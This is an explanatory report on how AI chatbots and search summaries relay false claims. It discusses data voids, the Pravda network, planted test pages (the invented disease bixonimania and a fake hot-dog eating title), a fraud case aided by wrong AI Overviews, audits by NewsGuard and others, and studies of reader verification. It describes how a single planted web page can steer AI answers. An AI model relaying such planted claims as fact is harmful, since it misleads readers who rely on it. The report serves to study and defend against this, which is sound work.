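# Individual Vigilance and Infrastructural Defenses against False Information Relayed by AI

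## How a false claim reaches the reader of an AI answer

Chatbots, search engines and research agents increasingly answer questions with a few paragraphs of prose instead of a list of links. An AI answer, meaning the text that such a system composes, often draws on web pages that the system fetched seconds earlier. A false claim in an AI answer may come from one of those pages, or the language model that wrote the answer may have produced it without any source. In either case, the claim is an AI-relayed falsehood. Readers can protect themselves by doubting, checking or rejecting the answer. The people who build, run and regulate the system can also stop the claim before anyone reads it, for instance by restricting which websites the system may use, or hold the operator liable for the error afterwards.

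How well individual vigilance and infrastructural defenses work depends a good deal on where the false claim entered the process, so this section follows a single question from start to finish.

### From web page to decision

Suppose someone hears a rumour about a biological laboratory in Armenia and asks a chatbot with web search whether it is true. The software turns the question into a search, a retrieval step picks some pages, a language model writes an answer from them, and the answer appears on the screen. The person reads it and then, for example, forwards the rumour or cancels a trip.

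A false claim has to start on a page somewhere. The Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, has carried very specific claims about laboratories in Armenia and Ukraine that mainstream outlets never covered. A data void is a topic on which reliable pages are scarce, so poor ones dominate the search results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, and *Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and boyd, showed how manipulators exploit such gaps. A false page may be propaganda, but it may also be an honest mistake, a joke on a forum, or a researcher's test, like the invented disease that chatbots later described as real. It may also be machine-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a growing concern among experts and journalists that AI search tools fill data voids with AI-generated pages.

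Retrieval determines which pages an AI answer draws on. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection for passages that match the question and adds the best ones to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle wrong answers from company chatbots and similar tools, list this method among the defenses because it can tie answers to a verified knowledge base if it is properly designed. The benefit depends mostly on that condition. Curated retrieval searches only a collection that someone has selected and maintains, whereas open web search can pass on anything on the web, including false claims. *SourceBench* (2026) paired models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had no web search of their own, with different search tools.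 A good search tool improved the answers more than switching to the model that reasons at length before replying.

An audit of the Pravda network's reach, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, shows retrieval failing in a data void, where a subject has little coverage. On April 22, 2025, it put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from each of two cities, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, often while casting doubt on it. Almost all 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's own stories. The paper concludes that gaps in coverage explain the citations better than "grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with falsehoods so that language models absorb them, but 13 prompts on one day cannot settle that. The two explanations also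 overlap, since whoever publishes the only story on a subject exploits a data void whether or not they meant to influence chatbots.

The model can then add a falsehood of its own, which engineers call hallucination. This happens when the model lacks the information and answers anyway, but also when the correct information was available. A less obvious failure is giving a bad source too much weight. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat thread in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, a source backed its figure with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, which is impossible for a sample of 2,400. The models identified the fault at least 95% of the time when asked to review that claim on its own, but mostly let it pass in the thread. Across the three test topics, impossible statistics added about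 74% as much pull on the models' estimates as valid ones did. In one run, the doubtful source gave 49% while the others were near 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning text that the interval looked suspicious, but still settled on 52–55%.

The reader sees none of this. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes how search has shifted from navigation, in which a person chooses among sources, to synthesis, in which the person reads a single answer in one voice. Links under the answer are supposed to make up for this loss, but they can also be wrong. The paper recounts an early test of ChatGPT Search by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, in which the tool confidently misattributed quotations in 146 of 200 attempts. A link that does not support the sentence above it is arguably worse than no link, because it makes the sentence look as if someone has already checked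 it.

### Two kinds of defense

Individual vigilance is protection that depends on the reader doubting, checking or rejecting a claim. Infrastructural defense is protection that someone builds into the system before the answer reaches the reader, or that the law imposes on the operator.

| Point in the chain | Infrastructural defense | Individual vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Signed provenance records for images and video; reliable reporting on neglected topics | Almost none |
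| Retrieval | Lists of approved or forbidden sites; curated retrieval | Almost none |
| Model | Training and instructions on weighing evidence | Almost none |
| Displayed answer | Human review before release | Source links, marks on uncertain passages, warnings |
| Reader | None | Prior training, doubt, checking |
| Decision | Legal liability of the operator | Refusal to act on an unchecked answer |

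Links and warnings could count as either infrastructure or vigilance. The operator provides them, but they work only if a reader acts on them, so they belong with vigilance. Liability comes last in the chain, and it gives the operator a reason to fix the earlier points. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

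*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) offers a theoretical basis for relying on readers to catch false claims. In it, Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, and that communication could not stay worthwhile without them. People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others, as long as they don't trust blindly. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear collisions because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else and pays more attention when somebody behaves oddly. Some of this vigilance concerns whether the source is competent and means well, and some concerns whether the claim fits with what the listener already knows.

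Other psychologists disagree, holding that people believe first and doubt later. Daniel Gilbert's group taught volunteers invented facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted volunteers during the signal, the volunteers tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the volunteers had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When later experimenters used statements that would matter to a listener if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

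That answer is convincing for conversation between people, and it even suggests that readers of AI answers will be more vigilant when the stakes are high. But source vigilance depends on knowing a speaker's track record and motives, and a single fluent voice that blends eight websites hides both. Content vigilance depends on background knowledge, which someone asking about an Armenian laboratory probably lacks. Sperber and colleagues also point out that fitting trust to each speaker, topic and situation takes effort, so people often fall back on a general impression, which will be good for a chatbot that is usually right.

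The case for changing the system comes from public policy, where *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) distinguishes two approaches. I-frame policy tries to help individuals choose better within the existing rules, while s-frame policy changes the rules, norms and institutions themselves. Chater and Loewenstein spent years on i-frame work and now think the emphasis on it was a mistake. They cite an analysis of 126 randomized trials by two large US "nudge units", government teams that test small changes to letters, forms and defaults. The average effect was 1.4%, against 8.7% for nudges in academic journals, and selective publication explained about 70% of the difference. They also argue that i-frame measures reduce support for larger ones. In one set of experiments, people who learned of a green-energy nudge became less willing to back a carbon tax, but their support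 recovered once they heard how little the nudge would achieve. Chater and Loewenstein add that companies opposed to regulation have long promoted individual responsibility for this reason.

None of those trials concerned false claims, so the 1.4% supports modest expectations but no stronger conclusion. However, *Countering Misinformation* applies the same split between individual and system-level measures to misinformation, and counts laws and data-sharing agreements as system-level. Chater and Loewenstein also concede that the two approaches work well together, as labels and taxes did against smoking, and that many system-level (s-frame) policies fail.

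William Bingley and four colleagues, in a commentary printed with Chater and Loewenstein's article, agree that nudges have disappointed but object that top-down measures also have a weakness. Such measures often exclude the people they are meant to help, and they have little success with people who distrust whoever imposes them, as resistance to COVID-19 lockdowns showed. The objection also applies to chatbots, since a reader who distrusts every outlet on one chatbot's approved list can take the question to another. Chater and Loewenstein's reply, *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), grants at least part of the point by giving behavioral scientists the task of working out how to build support for systemic reform.

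### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues divide a reader's response to an AI answer into skepticism (recognizing that the answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). These do not always occur together. The person with the Armenian rumour may suspect the answer and forward it anyway, or may disbelieve it without looking anything up. Attempted verification also needs to be distinguished from successful verification, because a person can make an honest attempt and still miss the error. This is likely in a data void, where the second search may lead to the source of the chatbot's error.

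A reader may become skeptical because something in the answer looks off, such as a contradiction or an odd number, or because they know that certain kinds of content, such as citations, figures and policy details, are wrong more often. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance and few measured skepticism directly, so when an intervention changes what people do, it is often unclear which step it changed. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes are easy to deploy but had the weakest and most mixed effects.

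### A simple model of who gets misled

A rough formula shows how the two kinds of defense trade off:

share misled = e × (1 − v × d)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of AI answers are false (e), 20% of readers check the answer they get (v), and 50% of checks on false answers find the error (d). Of 1,000 answers, each read by one person, 100 are false. Twenty of those 100 readers check and ten find the error, so 90 people, or 9%, are misled. If twice as many readers check, the share falls to 8%. If the operator halves the number of false answers instead, it falls to 4.5%. Even if every reader checked, 5% would still be misled, because half the checks fail. For checking alone to match the 4.5%, v × d, the share of false answers whose readers find the error, would have to rise from 10% to 55%.

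The invented figures make system-side measures look more effective than reader checking because they assume that checking is rare at the start. If v and d were both 90%, only 1.9% would be misled, leaving less for the operator to fix. The formula also assumes that everyone who skips the check believes the answer, that everyone who finds an error acts on it, and that all errors do equal harm.

The assumption that e, v and d do not influence one another is more doubtful. Readers may check less often as answers improve, which lowers v. An operator who removes the crude errors leaves the subtle ones, which are harder to catch, so d falls. False answers may also be concentrated in the data voids where checking works worst. If d were 10% for the false answers in the example, 9.8% of readers would be misled, and doubling the number who check would reduce that only to 9.6%.

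### Discrimination and general distrust

The formula also leaves out the 900 true answers. A reader who believes nothing is never misled but also learns nothing. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) notes that two people can get the same score on a test of true and false statements even if one believes everything and the other believes nothing.

Researchers therefore separate discrimination, which is how well someone tells true claims from false ones, from general distrust, which is a lower tendency to believe any claim. Suppose a reader believes 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and after some training believes 50% and 30%. The reader now believes fewer falsehoods, but the gap is still 20 points, so this is general distrust. If the figures had moved to 60% and 30%, the gap would have widened to 30 points, which is better discrimination. Across the 1,000 answers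 above, both changes prevent 10 false beliefs, but only general distrust also prevents 90 true ones.

Signal detection theory, which *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies to false health claims, has a more exact measure of discrimination called d′ (not the d of the formula above). It converts both percentages to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. The starting reader scores 0.51, the distrustful one 0.52 and the discriminating one 0.78.

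The starting reader is close to real readers. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants, who on average rated the accuracy of true news at 0.60 and false news at 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. People were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so Pfänder and Altay see more to gain from raising belief in true reports. But an experimenter had asked these participants to judge the news, and someone using a chatbot to get a task done may be far less guarded.

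Language models show the same two patterns. Pradhan and Goley tried instructions that told the models to check the statistics, including a checklist that named the exact faults to look for. They report that this produced blanket skepticism rather than discernment, though their figures look slightly better than that. They score a source's influence from 0 (the model's estimate follows the other sources) to 1 (it adopts the source's figure). With the checklist, the score for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. The model relied less on both, but it now gave valid statistics more weight than impossible ones, where before it had treated them almost the same. However, three of the six models gave the impossible figures about as much weight as before or more, and no operator would know in advance which faults to put on the list.

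Prebunking aims to teach people to tell reliable information from unreliable information. Before they meet a misleading claim or technique, they get a warning and a weakened example with its refutation. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire's inoculation theory, which, as *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025) explains, borrows its language from vaccination. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that prebunking games and videos improved this ability without making people more distrustful overall. The participants were judging news, where style and source can reveal a falsehood. An AI answer presents true and false claims in the same style, so the skill may not transfer.

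## False web pages repeated by chatbots and search summaries

A medical researcher in Sweden invented a disease, and a BBC reporter invented a hot-dog eating contest. Both published their inventions on the web to see whether AI answers would repeat them. Because they knew what they had made up, and where and when they had published it, these claims are easier to trace from page to answer than most falsehoods relayed by AI, whose sources are hard to identify.

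### An eye disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg teaches students how language models work. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she noticed few people knew where the training data come from, and she wanted an example she could trace from a loose mention of a condition to a full-blown disease. So in early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. They published two posts on the blogging platform Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for studies that have not been peer reviewed.

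The server received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) on April 15 and approved it ten days later. Its abstract gives a prevalence of roughly 1 in 90,000 and claims 92% accuracy for an image-analysis model. *Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on May 6, two days after submission, and reports a randomized trial in which blue light made people's eyelids pinker.

Anyone who read the papers through should have noticed that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, and at least one of the papers contains a sentence stating that all of it is made up. The trial's participants are "fifty made-up individuals". The acknowledgments name two characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, and the listed funder is the Professor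 Sideshow Bob Foundation. Osmanovic Thunström pointed out in an interview with Nature, quoted by La Nación (2026), that the disease's name was also a clue, because no eye condition would end in "mania", a psychiatric term.

Other faults take some knowledge to spot. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is green to red (blue is about 450 to 495). The trial sorts participants into skin types such as Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale it uses runs from I to VI. The abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, while a table in the paper lists fifty in each.

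The most obvious jokes are in the methods, the funding statement and the acknowledgments. Someone who saw only the trial's abstract would still find odd skin types, the wrong wavelengths and a title that ends in "an RCT with an r-BS design". The only oddity in the machine-learning paper's abstract is the wavelengths. Retrieval picks the passages that best match a question, so a search about pink eyelids would probably return an abstract and miss the mention of the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

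The chatbots repeated the claim. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT helped users work out whether their symptoms matched. Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave the prevalence as 1 in 90,000. That figure is in the abstract of the machine-learning preprint, so the error came from a page rather than from the model itself.

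Osmanovic Thunström had aimed to get the pages into the chatbots' training data. She knew that AI companies draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, but she expected some filter to keep the preprints out of the models, and was surprised that both they and the blog posts got through. At least some of the chatbots had probably found the pages by live search instead. In April 2024 the trial was not yet online and the machine-learning preprint had been up for less than a week, whereas training a model on new pages takes months.

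When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Most people with sore eyes would therefore never have heard of it, and those who did would have heard of it after the ordinary explanations had failed, when people are arguably most willing to accept a strange one.

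The disease then appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes at a hospital in India. In the discussion, they describe bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM is the medical abbreviation for dark circles) and cite the fake trial. All three are dermatologists, and their reference list contains the words "r-BS design", but neither the reviewers nor the editor objected. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made the disease look more credible to language models because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, though she gives no measurement of the effect.

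Cureus retracted the article on March 30, 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), lists three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and records that Banchhor and colleagues disagree with the decision. Nature ran its story on the hoax on April 7. Three days later Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content", after 23 months online. The other preprint is also gone. By then chatbots had become only slightly more skeptical. La Nación quotes one answer in which Copilot said bixonimania was not yet a widely recognized diagnosis, and one in which Perplexity called it an emerging term. Both answers leave a patient thinking that the diagnosis will eventually be recognized.

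A careful reader who opened either paper would have found the error in about a minute. Searching only for the name would have worked less well, because the search led to the blog posts, the preprints and, from November 2024, a journal article, all of which agreed. In the previous section's formula, d is the share of checks on false answers that find the error. Its value was low in this case, and each new page lowered it further.

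System controls would also have had mixed results. A rule that health answers draw only on peer-reviewed journals would have kept bixonimania out until the Cureus article appeared, and then might have let it in. The rule would have excluded genuine preprints too, where new medical findings often appear first. Checking the full text of a source before using it looks more promising. Pradhan and Goley found that models recognize impossible statistics when asked to review a claim by itself, so a separate screening step might well have flagged the phrase "fifty made-up individuals".

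Some commentators drew the opposite lesson and put the burden on people. *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, an essay that the vaccine alliance Gavi republished from The Conversation, argues that careful, critical thinking makes it "entirely possible to determine what is trustworthy". But its own evidence points the other way. At an event in Cambridge modeled on the television show *The Traitors*, four speakers presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest researchers got the most votes. One audience member found an astrophysicist's field, galactic archaeology, "too cool a name to exist", while an actor posing as a climate researcher was among the least suspected. The result proves little, because the two honest speakers would get the most votes by chance one time in six and the organizers had deliberately chosen outlandish topics, but the audience was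 wrong even though it was looking for deception.

### The hot-dog champion

Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimization (getting websites to rank well), told Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, that companies were changing AI answers simply by publishing articles on their own sites. To test this, Germain put a page entitled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his little-visited personal website in February 2026. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to be listed.

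Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes a false web page that took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, were confidently repeating its claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. One test can't explain the difference, which might come from the model, the search tool behind it or chance, but it does show that an AI answer could avoid repeating the claim.

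Germain repeated the trick with a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. During his interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host typed the query into Google and got a summary of the feats of two nonexistent officers, one in Portland and one in Miami.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title from Germain with a page of her own, but the chatbot still named him champion. Germain thinks this happened because more pages mentioned his claim by then: his own, several blog posts, and his BBC article, which described the claim as false. If he is right, the debunking made the chatbot more likely to repeat the claim, at least if the system counts mentions without registering what they say.

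Germain had no competition when he began. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's record of searches for the topic is a flat line. Commercial versions of the trick work on topics with more competition. Germain cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a post on a company's own site that ranked the company first. He also found answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the company behind it had put online, and financial advice that relied on sponsored content.

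A careful reader had a good chance of catching the hot-dog claim because, as Germain says, anyone who visited a site calling its owner the world's greatest would suspect bias. An AI answer removes that cue, and he says that people seldom click through to the source. Even those who do may not find the claim on the linked page. An AI system could apply the same test before it answers, by refusing to state as fact anything whose only source is the person who benefits. That rule would also have kept many of the company rankings from being repeated as fact, along with some true claims that only a company bothers to publish.

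Germain advises sorting questions by topic. He considers AI answers reliable on matters where many sources agree, such as Plato's main ideas, and much less so on product recommendations, breaking news or a local restaurant. For health and money, he would always go to the original source. Ray goes further, telling users to assume that they are "being manipulated" until better systems exist (quoted in Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). Following her rule would also lead readers to distrust true answers about Plato. Germain's advice at least tries to help readers tell true answers from false ones, by directing their doubt to topics where planted pages face little competition.

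### Google's spam policy

On May 15, 2026, three months after the hot-dog test, Google changed the definition of spam in its rules for websites. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly", and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* lists the change as a clarification, and Ticong reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules. If so, the rules were in force in February, when a joke on a personal site reached Google's summaries in less than a day.

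Google says that sites that break the policy may rank lower or be removed from its results, the usual penalties for spam. It detects violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human review. Since April 2026 Google may also act on reports from the public, so a reader who notices a violation can help protect others by reporting it.

The policy is an infrastructural defense that forbids deceptive techniques, such as hidden text, bought links or mass-produced pages, but not false statements. Germain's page used none of the listed techniques, although the policy's broad definition would cover it because he meant to manipulate the answer. Bixonimania is a harder case because the papers about it appeared on Preprints.org in the ordinary way, and demoting the server would also demote thousands of honest studies. Google can act only after someone detects a page, and by then the answer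 may have misled readers. The policy also binds only Google, so a page removed from AI Overviews can still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

Twelve days later Google extended a second measure, called preferred sources, to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. It lets readers pick the outlets they want to see more often. That may help with news, but it would not have helped with the claims about hot-dog eating among technology reporters, because none of the chosen outlets had covered the subject.

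### The player who was not on the team

Neither planted test seems to have hurt anyone, but a criminal case in the United States did involve losses. On August 24, 2026, the FBI arrested Daejon Love, 35, and Taylor Jamie Chan, 18, and prosecutors charged them with wire fraud and conspiracy, according to Field Level Media's *Feds say fake 49ers player swindled $1.3M from women* (2026). The authorities allege that Love met women on dating apps while posing as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and that Chan posed as his financial advisor. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the pair allegedly took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women in four states for nonexistent investments and persuaded some of them to take out loans.

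Several of the women had doubts and looked Love up. He had spent years presenting himself on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured 49ers receiver. According to the court document, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player" because of those posts. Love allegedly also used the error by posting a screenshot of a Google summary that named him as a wide receiver for the team.

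Accounts differ on how deliberate this was. WSB-TV's *Man posing as NFL player may have dozens more catfishing victims* (2026), which reports 35 further potential victims, states that the suspects used AI to manipulate Google's results so that searches would not expose them. The passage that Dupré quotes from the court document says only that the false answers followed from Love's social media posts. The word "occasionally" also leaves unclear how many of the women saw an AI answer, and how many would have kept their money without one. It is not known how much of the $1.3 million was lost because of the AI answers, and no court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

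Still, urging people to be more skeptical would not fix the failure in this case, because these women were suspicious and did check. In the terms of the earlier formula, v was high and d was low. An effective check uses a source the suspect did not create. The 49ers, for example, publish their roster, and a player under contract appears on it even when injured. Few people would think to look there when a summary at the top of the page already answers their question.

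Software that answers questions like "does this person play for this team?" could do this for them by requiring confirmation from the team or the league, and treating a person's own posts only as a record of what that person claims. A cruder control would exclude social media altogether. Researchers at Cornell Tech have tested source blocking on research agents, but even if it works, it also removes everything true that people post on those sites. Google's spam policy is poorly suited to this case because the false statements were on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, which Google is not going to drop from its results because of one man's profile.

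### How common is the problem?

Planted pages prove that chatbots and search summaries can repeat false information. Audits are meant to find out how often this happens, by putting a fixed set of questions to several chatbots and counting the bad answers.

The most quoted figures come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in response to 18% of its test questions in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the reason for the rise is still instructive. Over that year, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, partly because they could now search the web. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose from about 26% (18 of 69) to 35%, much less than a doubling. The share of all questions on which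 they debunked the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

The audit of the Pravda network in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, described in the previous section, found a far lower rate, with 5% of answers supporting the false claim. In July 2026 NewsGuard and the US public radio network NPR put 30 questions about 15 false narratives to six chatbots, and about three quarters of the answers debunked the claim. They also compared the chatbots with ordinary search links and search summaries. The comparison is useful because a person who gives up on chatbots will go back to a search engine.

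| Test | Claims | Questions | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 10 false news claims | Neutral, leading and malicious | Answers that repeat the claim | 18% |
| Harvard audit, April 2025 | Kremlin-linked claims | 13 prompts, some broad and some narrow | Answers that support the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false news claims | Neutral, leading and malicious | Answers that repeat the claim | 35% |
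| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false narratives | 30 questions | Answers that debunk the claim | About 75% |

The figures in the table, which rise from 18% to 35% and fall back to 25%, are not a reliable trend, partly because the tests used different claims. In the Harvard audit, each prompt accounts for 32 of the 416 answers. Replacing one prompt that caused no errors with one that every chatbot got wrong every time would have raised the 5% figure to 13%. NewsGuard picks falsehoods that are spreading at the time of the test, and some of those will be too new for anyone to have refuted.

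The results also depend on how the questions are worded. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, with a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and in the manner of someone trying to produce propaganda. If, hypothetically, 15%, 35% and 55% of the answers to these questions were false, the average would be 35%, but someone who asked neutrally would get a false answer 15% of the time. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request is a real problem, but a different one from a chatbot that relays falsehoods, because the person asking already knows what they want to hear.

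Coding rules, which auditors use to sort answers into categories, can change the result even more. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers about false claims, 60 debunk the claim, 10 repeat it as fact, 10 are refusals and 20 present it as disputed. An auditor who counts repetitions gets 10%. Excluding refusals from the total gives 11%, and counting every answer that fails to debunk the claim gives 40%. In the NPR test, a quarter of answers did not debunk the claim, so at most a quarter repeated it, and the true share could be much lower.

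None of these audits measures e, the share of false answers among all the answers that people actually get. They all start from claims that the auditors already know to be false, while most people ask about recipes, software and homework. To estimate e, a researcher would have to take a random sample of real questions and check each answer. The audits are better suited to comparing chatbots on the same day with the same questions, and to finding out which kinds of question get false answers.

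### Grooming or data voids

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, used the term "LLM grooming" in February 2025 for the flooding of the web that it attributed to the Pravda network. By the project's estimate, the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year on sites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. The project argues that the articles must therefore be intended for machines. A month later, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of test answers. The Harvard audit disputes this account and attributes such answers mostly to the data void.

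The disagreement is partly about motive, which no audit of chatbots can settle, because a network can try to groom language models and fail. On the mechanism, the planted tests give some support to the data-void side. Germain needed one page, and Osmanovic Thunström's team had at most three online when chatbots first repeated the claim. In both cases the false answers appeared within days or weeks, too soon for training to explain. Flooding the web wasn't necessary because nobody else had written about the subject. Notopoulos's failure suggests that once other pages cover a topic, a newcomer needs more pages or better-connected ones, and bulk publishing might then start to help.

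Voids also form around questions too silly for anyone to answer seriously. Few reliable pages discuss how many rocks a person should eat, and Google's summaries once included advice, attributed to geologists at Berkeley, to eat at least one small rock per day.

A simple way to tell the two mechanisms apart is to ask the same model with web search switched off. If the false claim persists, it is in the model itself, and deleting the page will not remove it. If it disappears, it came from retrieval, and the fix can take effect as soon as the search tool stops returning the page.

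The two diagnoses call for different defenses. Defenses against grooming include filtering training data, blocklisting the network's sites, and Google's ban on mass-produced pages. All of these depend on an identifiable culprit, and none would have caught a personal website with a single page about hot dogs. The remedy for a data void is to publish reliable information on the subject or to have the system tell users that it found too little to support an answer.

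Publishing a debunking has had mixed results. Chatbots' answers about bixonimania became more skeptical as the hoax came to light, but Germain reported that debunking his own hot-dog title strengthened it. A retrieval system that can't tell a page that asserts a claim from one that refutes it will count both as support for the claim. A system that admits ignorance avoids this problem, but it needs a threshold for when to do so. Requiring two independent sources would have stopped the hot-dog page. It would have stopped bixonimania only if the software could detect that the Cureus article relied on the preprint and that one team had written everything else. Many real rare diseases are also documented in only a handful of papers, often by the same few doctors, so a system strict enough to reject bixonimania could leave patients with those diseases without an answer.

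## Do readers check AI answers?

Several of the women in the 49ers case looked Daejon Love up before they sent money. Google has argued that its users can likewise check AI answers, but a Munich court held the company liable for false claims in AI Overviews, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center on automated decision-making. The strength of Google's argument depends on how often people check and how often a check finds the error.

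### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 online volunteers six multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each question appeared next to a chatbot's answer that included links. Three of the six answers were wrong, which the volunteers did not know. They could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened Google's results, or use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they opened, which is more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they checked.

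One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study. The chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study. For each question, Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a hurried search could easily turn up a page with the same answer.

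The regression results imply that the volunteers picked the right option about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right, and 25–30% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. When the chatbot was wrong, they adopted its answer a little under half the time and chose a different wrong answer roughly a quarter of the time.

Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. The volunteers rejected about 30% of the right answers, which matters a lot when a chatbot is usually right. At the same rates, readers given 1,000 answers by a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would accept about 45 false answers and reject 270 true ones. The rates probably wouldn't hold, since people who meet fewer errors have less reason to doubt, but readers would still reject many true answers.

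Whether someone checked was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 volunteers, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Volunteers who trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere, and those who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were somewhat more likely to. But volunteers were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Many wrote afterwards that they checked when an answer sounded wrong, so the wrong answers evidently didn't sound wrong to them. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links.

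The table gives the factor by which each trait or behavior multiplied the odds of choosing the right option. Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation, except the one for warm style, which compares two versions of the chatbot. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Trait or behavior | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7* | 0.7* | 1.1 |
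| Belief that the question was hard for a chatbot | 0.2* | 2.5* | 0.8* |
| Familiarity with AI terms | 0.9 | 1.5* | 1.2 |
| Warm style | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Number of other AI sources opened | 1.7* | 1.1 | 1.2* |
| Number of ordinary web pages opened | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Trust helped when the chatbot was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects canceled out. Doubting the chatbot's ability helped people when it was wrong but hurt them more when it was right. This is general distrust, as defined earlier. Familiarity with AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" comes closest to better discrimination, because it helped when the chatbot was wrong and did no measurable harm when it was right. But the volunteers rated their own familiarity and trust after the task, so those who had caught the chatbot in an error may have reported less trust because of it.

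### Warmth and second opinions

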